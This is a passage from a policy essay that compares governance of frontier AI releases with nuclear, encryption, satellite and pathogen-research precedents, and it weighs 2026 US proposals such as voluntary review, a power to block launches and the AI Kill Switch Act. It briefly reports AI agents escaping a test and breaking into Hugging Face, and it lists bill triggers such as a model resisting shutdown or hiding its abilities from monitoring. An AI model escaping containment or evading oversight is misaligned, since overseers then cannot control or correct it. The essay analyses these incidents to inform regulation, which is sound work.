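10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 32,000 chips for 90 days. Few organisations could assemble that many in secret.

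Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so chips are a scarce material only for making the first copy. The weights of Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, would fit on about 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Making another copy requires no new training run, whereas a second bomb requires another 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

The number of chips needed to train a given model falls as developers find better training methods. If it halved every year, a model that needed 32,000 chips today would need 4,000 in three years. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has never fallen that fast. Inspectors also can't tell from a data centre's chips whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions, whereas highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses.

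Chinese developers provide a partial test of chip controls, since American export rules have limited their access to chips for years. Their largest released model fell well short of the old American threshold, yet the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were only months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Distillation may partly explain why the lag was so short, and it might have been shorter still without the export rules. But chip controls seem to have delayed competitors by only months, while uranium controls slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by decades.

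### The dispute over bird flu papers

In late 2011 two research teams with American funding reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. The virus rarely passed between humans, but by February 2013 it had killed 364 of the 615 people with confirmed infections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013). Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam had sent its paper to the American journal *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin had sent its own to *Nature*, in Britain.

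US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December its members voted unanimously to recommend that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board could not require this. It did not want to withhold the details from scientists with a legitimate need for them, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

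Supporters of redaction feared that the full papers would give an attacker instructions, or lead more laboratories to make viruses that might escape. Opponents thought the details could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in birds before it reached people. The Congressional Research Service found that the experts disagreed mostly about how likely these outcomes were, and that there was no accepted way to estimate the probabilities.

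In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. At a meeting at the World Health Organization in February, 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries called for full publication. In March the board reconsidered revised versions of the papers and reversed itself, unanimously on one and by 12 votes to 6 on the other, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). Both papers appeared that spring and summer.

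The board had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. According to Ken Berns, a board member quoted in *One Study, Two Paths*, another reason was that there was no good international way to send the missing details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job. American policy also treated basic research as either open or classified, with nothing in between. Classifying Fouchier's work in Washington would not have settled what he could publish from Rotterdam. The Dutch government, however, made him get an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*.

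The board had in effect proposed staged access for a scientific paper. The proposal failed partly because somebody would have had to vet every reader, and any reader could pass on a copy. A company that hosts its own model already vets its partners and can end their access. The failure is therefore poor evidence against programmes like Project Glasswing, but it is more relevant to open weights and to written discoveries, such as the attacks on encryption that AI companies disclosed in 2026.

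### Review before the work begins

By the time the board saw the papers, the modified viruses already existed and could have escaped. Later American rules moved the main decision earlier, to when a scientist applies for funding.

According to Epstein, every later policy up to 2024 followed the structure of a 2013 framework for H5N1. The framework described which proposals needed extra review, listed the conditions they had to meet, and sent those proposals to officials above the agency that wanted to fund them. He considers one condition the most important and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. Under this principle, scientists should not make a pathogen that nature would be very unlikely to produce, because the research would then be the main way it could cause a pandemic.

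In 2014 government laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. That October the White House stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, unless the work was urgently necessary. New review rules replaced the pause in December 2017. A broader policy followed in 2024 but never took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, and President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

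The order told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning research that makes a pathogen more harmful in certain ways, and gave the White House 120 days to replace the 2024 policy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) ended its support for such work in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight and suspended the rest, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. Reason (2025) reported that the White House missed its deadline. The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late (United States Government, 2026).

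The policy bans federal money for dangerous experiments, and has a separate procedure for those that might turn out to be dangerous:

1. The scientist states in writing whether the proposal could fall into the dangerous class.
2. If it could, she and a committee at her institution assess the risks and plan how to avoid a dangerous result.
3. An independent federal board reviews the plan, within 90 days if practicable, and makes a recommendation.
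4. If the agency funds the work, the committee checks it at least once a year.

A scientist whose work might have become dangerous must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. If she doesn't, she or her institution could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The government was supposed to set up the board by 18 October and issue detailed guidance by 17 November. By early December there was little public sign of either. In September the NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still said flagged projects would stay paused until the agency had its own requirements. The pause affected 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu.

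The AI equivalent would be a review before a training run. It could cover theft and break-ins like those that happened during tests in 2026, both of which a rule about launches misses. But the government controls biology research mainly through federal funding, and private investors pay for frontier models. Even in biology, the 2026 policy doesn't ban privately funded experiments. A virologist can also usually say beforehand which property she wants to change, while an AI developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. A review before training would probably have to focus on the company's security and testing plans, and leave the model's abilities for a second review.

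"No Blue Sky" also has an awkward equivalent in AI. A developer could justify building a model that finds flaws by arguing that a rival will soon have one, so defenders should get theirs first. That argument is reasonable, but every company in a race can make it.

### Defining the dangerous class

The 2012 American rules on pathogen research listed 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experimental effect. A project needed extra scrutiny only if it involved something from each list. A scientist could check this in minutes, but the list of pathogens and toxins included no coronaviruses.

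The 2026 policy covers any biological agent. The test is whether the work could lead to one of seven outcomes, such as easier transmission or resistance to treatment, and cause "significant negative societal consequences". In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the ban, welcomed this flexibility because no list can cover everything biologists might do. Marc Lipsitch of Stanford University has long wanted stricter controls, but said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

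A broad definition mostly catches harmless work when dangerous work is rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 projects are dangerous, and a rule flags all 20 along with 480 harmless ones. Then 96% of the reviews are unnecessary. This may be acceptable if a review takes a week, but much less so if the projects stop for over a year, as the tuberculosis research did.

AI regulators face the same choice. A threshold based on training operations works like the list of pathogens, while the classified cyber benchmark in Executive Order 14409 is based on effects. Effects are easier to test in AI because officials can try a finished model on a simulated network, while nobody can ethically test whether a new virus spreads between people. But AI developers cannot see the benchmark, whereas scientists can read the seven outcomes.

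The biology policy treats AI leniently. It generally allows federal funding for purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless a country or institution of concern takes part. The rules apply once a scientist proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that a White House group will monitor how AI and biology develop together, and that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had signed a letter in June calling for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Such screening would control material, which the nuclear history suggests is the more promising kind of control.

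### Supporters and critics of the comparisons

The best-known nuclear comparison is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modelled on the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors and building up a state's own economic and military strength.

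To deter a rival's AI project, a state has to act before the project succeeds, so it has to judge its purpose while it is still unfinished. Nuclear deterrence mostly avoids this problem because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else. A state could mistake a data centre built to serve customers for a bid for dominance, and sabotage could start the conflict it was supposed to prevent.

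The part about rogue actors matters more for launches. In a related proposal in 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that the largest AI projects might eventually need an international inspectorate like the IAEA. Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation as a goal for AI and favour resilience over limits on release.

The four features used for encryption and satellites support each side on different points. All four favour control of nuclear weapons, because bombs are expensive to reproduce, few countries can supply the material, inspectors can count it, and hospitals do not need enriched uranium to protect themselves from an attack. Training a frontier model resembles building a bomb in the first three respects, though less strongly. Published weights resemble bombs in none of these respects, so the critics are right about open models. For a hosted model, each month of control does more harm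 than it did for uranium, because defenders need access to the model.

Pathogen research is a more mixed precedent. Papers are easy to copy, foreign laboratories can do similar work, and governments mainly see the projects they fund. But few people need the virus itself, though vaccine developers and health officials in many countries may need the findings. Of the four precedents, pathogen research is the closest to a model that finds software flaws, because its results are dual use in the same way.

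| Precedent | What the government controlled | Who decided | How long control held | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Exports of software with strong keys | The State Department, then Commerce | PGP spread abroad from 1991; most limits ended in 2000 | Weak security for foreign users, and flaws that researchers were still finding in 2015 |
| Satellite images | The detail and timing of images from American companies | Commerce, through NOAA, with the security agencies | Until foreign companies sold similar images, mostly after 2006; some limits remain | Business moved abroad; journalists and aid groups lost evidence |
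| Nuclear weapons | Information, material and plants | The Atomic Energy Commission and its successors | Four years from the first American test to the first Soviet one; control of material still mostly holds | Britain and Canada lost access to work they had contributed to; a court silenced a magazine for six months |
| Pathogen research | Mainly federal money for certain experiments | Funding agencies, after review by other officials or experts | The request to redact lasted about three months; the 2014 funding pause lasted three years | Delays to useful work, including research on tuberculosis |

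## Where a release policy could sit

The precedents put the power to stop a release in different hands. A satellite company can read the criteria for a licence before it applies, and officials have 60 days to answer. In June 2026 Anthropic got a letter and 90 minutes. Any release policy for frontier models has to answer six questions:

1. What capability triggers it? Officials could count training operations, test how well a model attacks networks, or wait for an accident.
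2. Who tests the model? It could be the developer, an auditor the developer pays, or officials.
3. Who decides whether the release goes ahead? Testers can give advice without having a veto.
4. What happens when time runs out? The release can go ahead by default, or it can wait.
5. How can the company, or anyone else, challenge a decision?
6. Which level of access does it cover? A rule about public launches does nothing about use inside the company.

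*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) distinguishes a governance process from discretion. A governance process has published thresholds, fixed timelines, results that outsiders can understand, and officials who answer for them, while discretion depends on relationships and often on politics. De Mooy accepts that the tests themselves may have to stay classified. But export rules have long included public limits, such as those on encryption key length or processor speed, and a similar limit for AI could let developers know when to expect a review without revealing the tests.

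The rule for missed review deadlines matters most if the testers are short of staff. Suppose an agency can review 10 models a year and companies submit 15. If a model can launch once the deadline passes, five launch unreviewed every year. If models have to wait, the queue reaches 15 after three years. The last model in it will wait another year and a half, and open-weight models would probably have overtaken it by then.

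Five positions are prominent in the American debate:

| | Developer decides | Voluntary review | Power to block | Resident examiners | Emergency shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Harm or false promises | A classified cyber threshold | Unacceptable risk, according to an outside assessment | A published hazard level | A serious incident outside testing |
| Who tests | The developer | Officials, and auditors the company hires | Independent assessors | Federal staff inside the company | Nobody before launch |
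| Who decides | The developer | The developer, but officials help to choose partners | A federal agency | Not specified | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| When time runs out | No deadline | The company can go ahead after 30 days | Depends on the statute | Not specified | The company's petition fails after five days without an answer |
| How to challenge it | Ordinary lawsuits | No formal route | Depends on the statute | Not specified | Petition, then a federal appeals court |
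| Access covered | Any, once it causes harm | Early access to closed models | Deployment | Training onwards | Models already in use |

### The developer decides

David Sacks and Neil Chilson would leave the launch decision to the developer and rely on the law to address any harm afterwards. Chilson also supports voluntary testing.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from sealed research systems to use by staff, and another before customers get it. An internal advisory group can review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee them. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that a company's own rules can stop a launch. But it strengthened those rules only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

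Sacks is a venture capitalist, and delays would hurt the kind of company he invests in. He was among those who pushed back against the draft order with a 90-day review, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Chilson has worked for organisations that favour light regulation, but neither his background nor Sacks's makes their arguments wrong.

The main objection to relying on lawsuits is that they deter little when an attack is hard to trace or causes more damage than the developer can pay for. Supporters reply that a determined attacker would use another model anyway. That is fair when a comparable model is already available, but not for the first model with a new ability.

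### Voluntary review and self-policing

The Trump administration combines the review under Executive Order 14409 with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The companies promised internal controls, external auditors and board committees. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

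This arrangement suits both sides. The administration gets some oversight without slowing companies it wants to stay ahead of China, and the companies avoid a statute and choose their own auditors.

Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review, and he called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. But neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose who took part, so outsiders can't tell whether a review has ever led a company to change a model.

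In a letter to the Senate that month, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups objected that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow. They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

Supporters of the voluntary approach can reply that it already exists, while Congress has passed nothing, and that officials can revise it within weeks when models improve. These advantages depend on companies cooperating, and the companies that refuse may be the ones whose models most need a review.

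### A statutory power to block

In an essay published days before the June export order, Dario Amodei argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. Rozenshtein, quoting the essay, noted that Amodei also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Amodei's proposal followed the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they can carry passengers.

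Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a gentler version in July. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* described a standards body that the AI companies would fund under government oversight, much as Wall Street firms fund their regulator, Finra. Most of its board would be independent. At first, companies would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the plan to some degree.

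OpenAI's position has changed. Its June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), warned of growing risks from cyberattacks, biology and AI that speeds up its own development. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi reported that the company wanted mandatory CAISI evaluations of the most capable models, but "not to approve or block deployments". In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules.

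On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further, writing that progress past successive capability thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place", according to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026). This comes close to a permission system if a public body judges the demonstration, but much less so if the company does.

These executives would benefit from some of their own proposals. Anthropic already pays for extensive testing, and a law would make its rivals pay too. OpenAI wants federal rules to replace state laws on the same risks, which would leave it with one set to follow. Large companies can also afford an assessment more easily than small ones, although Hassabis would exempt start-ups. Still, a company that asks for a power to block launches could have its own models blocked.

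Political abuse is the most serious worry. A federal judge has already found that the government retaliated against Anthropic, and an agency with a veto could retaliate more quietly by never finishing a review. Amodei could answer that the government already has a crude veto through export control, and that a statute with written criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal would give a company more protection than it had in June. That answer is convincing only if Congress includes those protections and limits the government's use of export orders to bypass them.

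Dean Ball suggested another protection in a comment that thezvi quoted. He wanted CAISI, a civilian agency, to keep most of its model testing unclassified, because secret testing is more likely to turn into a licensing system.

### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) names no author or organisation, so readers cannot judge the interests behind the proposal. It appeals to "decades of national security expertise" and would give the security agencies a large role.

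Under the framework, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to agree on a scale of hazards covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. They would test the scale against real incidents and publish it. Each level would require certain safeguards, much as a laboratory handling a more dangerous virus needs stronger containment.

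Under the framework, federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check safeguards against theft and misuse while a model was still in development. They would not oversee content moderation or business decisions. The framework also proposes testing for AI used in high-risk military and intelligence work, and civil liability for companies that knowingly hide serious risks.

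It does not specify whether an examiner could stop a launch, how long a review could take, or how a company could appeal. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows why these details matter. Federal Reserve supervisors had found serious weaknesses at the bank well before it failed, but the Fed's own review concluded that they had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix them.

Examiners who spend years inside one company may also come to see things its way. They would be expensive to hire, because AI companies pay people with the same skills very well. Ten examiners at each of five companies, paid $300,000 each, would cost $15 million a year, more than CAISI's budget of about $10 million.

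That would still be a small sum for the federal government. Rotating the examiners would make them less likely to grow too close to a company. They would also see things that launch reviews miss. For example, an examiner with access to Anthropic's test records might have found its models' break-ins sooner.

### Emergency shutdown

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July. That was a day after Altman admitted that OpenAI's agent had got out of a test, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The sponsors had drafted the bill before his admission, though they had a political reason to act quickly.

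Under the sponsors' draft of 13 July, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), large developers would have to be able to suspend users, stop a model from answering requests and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA, could order any of these after a "covered incident". Such an incident includes:

- a model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down
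- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring
- a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing" would not count. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to comply in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Violating the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day.

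CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argued that a compulsory shutdown mechanism would be a target for attackers. The Clipper Chip was an NSA encryption device from 1993 with built-in government access, and a researcher found a serious flaw in it a year later. The article also objected that the testing exemption would exclude the incidents that led to the bill.

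For hosted models, the first objection seems exaggerated, because developers can already switch them off. Anthropic did so within hours in June. The bill would mainly change who can order a shutdown. The objection is stronger for a model that helps run a power grid, though the draft tells officials to consider that risk and the use of backup systems.

The testing exemption is a more serious flaw. The draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that OpenAI's agents had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face. But the draft does not define "other structured testing". Congress could easily settle the matter by covering any model that reaches an outside system.

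### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on AI oversight, transparency and accountability, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. California's law, SB 53, mainly applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large developer must publish its safety policy, report on each new model when it launches, and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours.

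Neither state requires approval for a launch. Their laws fit between leaving the decision to the developer and voluntary federal review, since the company still decides but has to disclose more. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argued that how California carries out its law would affect AI policy across the country and abroad. That seems right, because a company is unlikely to write a separate safety policy for each state.

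Congress will partly decide whether these laws survive. OpenAI's June blueprint would override state laws on frontier risks. In their September letter, ARI and its allies asked Congress to set a minimum standard and let states go further.

### Congress after the elections

Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, put their majorities at 56 of 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 of 435 in the House. He hosts a podcast for the non-profit 80,000 Hours and wants much stronger rules. On his figures, if every Democrat supported a bill, it would still need:

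- 4 Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster
- 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto

Wiblin thought an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, but that overriding a veto would be much harder. He thought measures with support in both parties, such as protecting model weights from theft, had the best chances. He also saw some signs of large majorities for whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches. Congress could attach money for CAISSI to a spending or defence bill that the president would find hard to veto.

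None of the current bills will carry over automatically. They expire with the present Congress in early January, so sponsors have to introduce them again. They include:

- the AI Kill Switch Act
- the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, which would set national rules for assessing models, auditing companies and reporting incidents
- Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, under which developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents
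- a bipartisan bill for independent security audits by auditors that the Commerce Department accredits

In September, senators were also discussing a "duty of care" under which the Commerce Secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

The incoming majority has not settled on a plan. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reported that Senator John Hickenlooper wanted a special committee and strong requirements for outside evaluation. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, opposed the special committee but hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's leading Democrat, published principles in October that included a federal role in testing,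 according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). MeriTalk reported that Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Homeland Security Committee, promised that one of its first hearings would be about AI risks.

Senator Bernie Sanders would go well beyond all five positions. His bill would stop work on advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. He plans to revive the bill in January.

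### Four cases

The five positions often lead to the same result, even though they give the decision to different people.

| | Developer decides | Voluntary review | Power to block | Resident examiners | Emergency shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model with a narrow jailbreak | Company repairs it | Company repairs it, perhaps with officials' help | Stays online if assessors find little added risk | Examiners check the repair | No order without an incident |
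| Model as capable as one already public | Launches | Government may see it first, then it launches | Depends on what counts as unacceptable risk | Launches with the safeguards for its level | Launches |
| Open weights | Company publishes | Outside the current review | Agency could stop publication | High levels might rule it out | Can stop only the hosted copy |
| Flaw in widely used cryptography | Company chooses what to do | Company may tell officials | No power over the discovery | Examiners probably learn of it | No order |

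**A narrow jailbreak.** A common scale for jailbreaks could make disputes like the one over Fable 5 easier to settle. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has drafted one that rates how much ability a jailbreak adds, how widely it works, and how easy it is to find and use. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a capability score of 0 means no improvement on existing tools, and 3 means roughly the ability of the model without safeguards. The draft is open for comment until 21 December.

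If Anthropic's account was right, the Fable 5 jailbreak would have scored about 0 for capability, and none of the five positions would have given a good reason to take the model offline worldwide. At a score of 3, the positions would lead to different responses. An agency with the power to block models could suspend this one during the repair if that power covered models already on sale. Under the Kill Switch Act, an agency would probably have to wait for an incident. Sacks and Chilson would trust the company to act, even though doing so would mean losing sales.

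**An equally capable rival.** A second model with the same abilities adds risk because it gives attackers another set of safeguards to try. If each company's safeguards stop 90% of attackers, independently of the others, then 10% of attackers get through when there is one model, 19% when there are two (1 − 0.9² = 0.19), and 41% when there are five.

Blocking only the latest model would therefore reduce the risk slightly, but it would protect the company that launched first from competition. Hazard levels deal with this better because they would require equally strong safeguards from both companies. A law that compares each launch only with existing models would allow all five.

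On 1 December Jeff Bezos announced Ergo, an open-weight Amazon model that anyone can download, modify and build into commercial products. It has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses 55 billion for each token. Amazon did not sign the White House Accord, and the review framework under Executive Order 14409 reportedly leaves out open models.

Many proposed thresholds might miss Ergo as well. If Amazon trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb gives

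6 × 5.5 × 10¹⁰ × 3 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵ operations,

a tenth of California's threshold. On chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour, that is about $14 million of computing. The Kill Switch Act would apply only above $100 million. None of this means that Ergo is dangerous, but the same arithmetic would apply to a model of the same size that was very good at writing exploits.

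A power to block releases could stop a dangerous model's weights from being published if it covered open models, as Hassabis wants. The November framework might have the same effect indirectly, because a company can hardly protect weights from theft while letting the public download them.

**A flaw in cryptography.** Blocking a launch does not help once the company's staff know how to break a widely used code. Resident examiners would probably hear of the discovery early, and Moran's reporting bill might require the company to report it within seven days if it counted as a dangerous capability. But none of the five positions determines who decides whether to publish the flaw. Examiners from an intelligence agency would also bring the NSA's conflict of interest into the company.

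### Disagreements about values

No one who holds any of the five positions argues against testing frontier models before launch, and they would all want a company to fix a serious flaw in its safeguards. Some of their disagreements are about facts, and better evidence could show how often officials find a danger the developer missed, how much liability changes a company's behaviour, and how soon rivals catch up.

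Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. Suppose a launch has a 0.3% chance of leading to an attack that costs $40 billion, and a month's delay would prevent the attack but cost the company and its users $200 million. The expected loss from launching is

0.003 × $40 billion = $120 million.

More testing would not settle a disagreement about how much weight to give catastrophic losses. Someone who counts every dollar equally would launch, but someone who counts catastrophic losses double, perhaps because they include deaths that the dollar figure does not capture, would put the loss at $240 million and wait.

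Whether a company or a government should decide on a release is also partly a question of values. Evidence can show how often each gets a decision wrong, but some people may still care more about a preventable attack than about an official who silences a company for political reasons, and others may care more about the official. People also disagree about how much a French hospital's safety should count in an American decision, and about how long an intelligence agency may keep a security flaw secret when it exposes ordinary people's messages.
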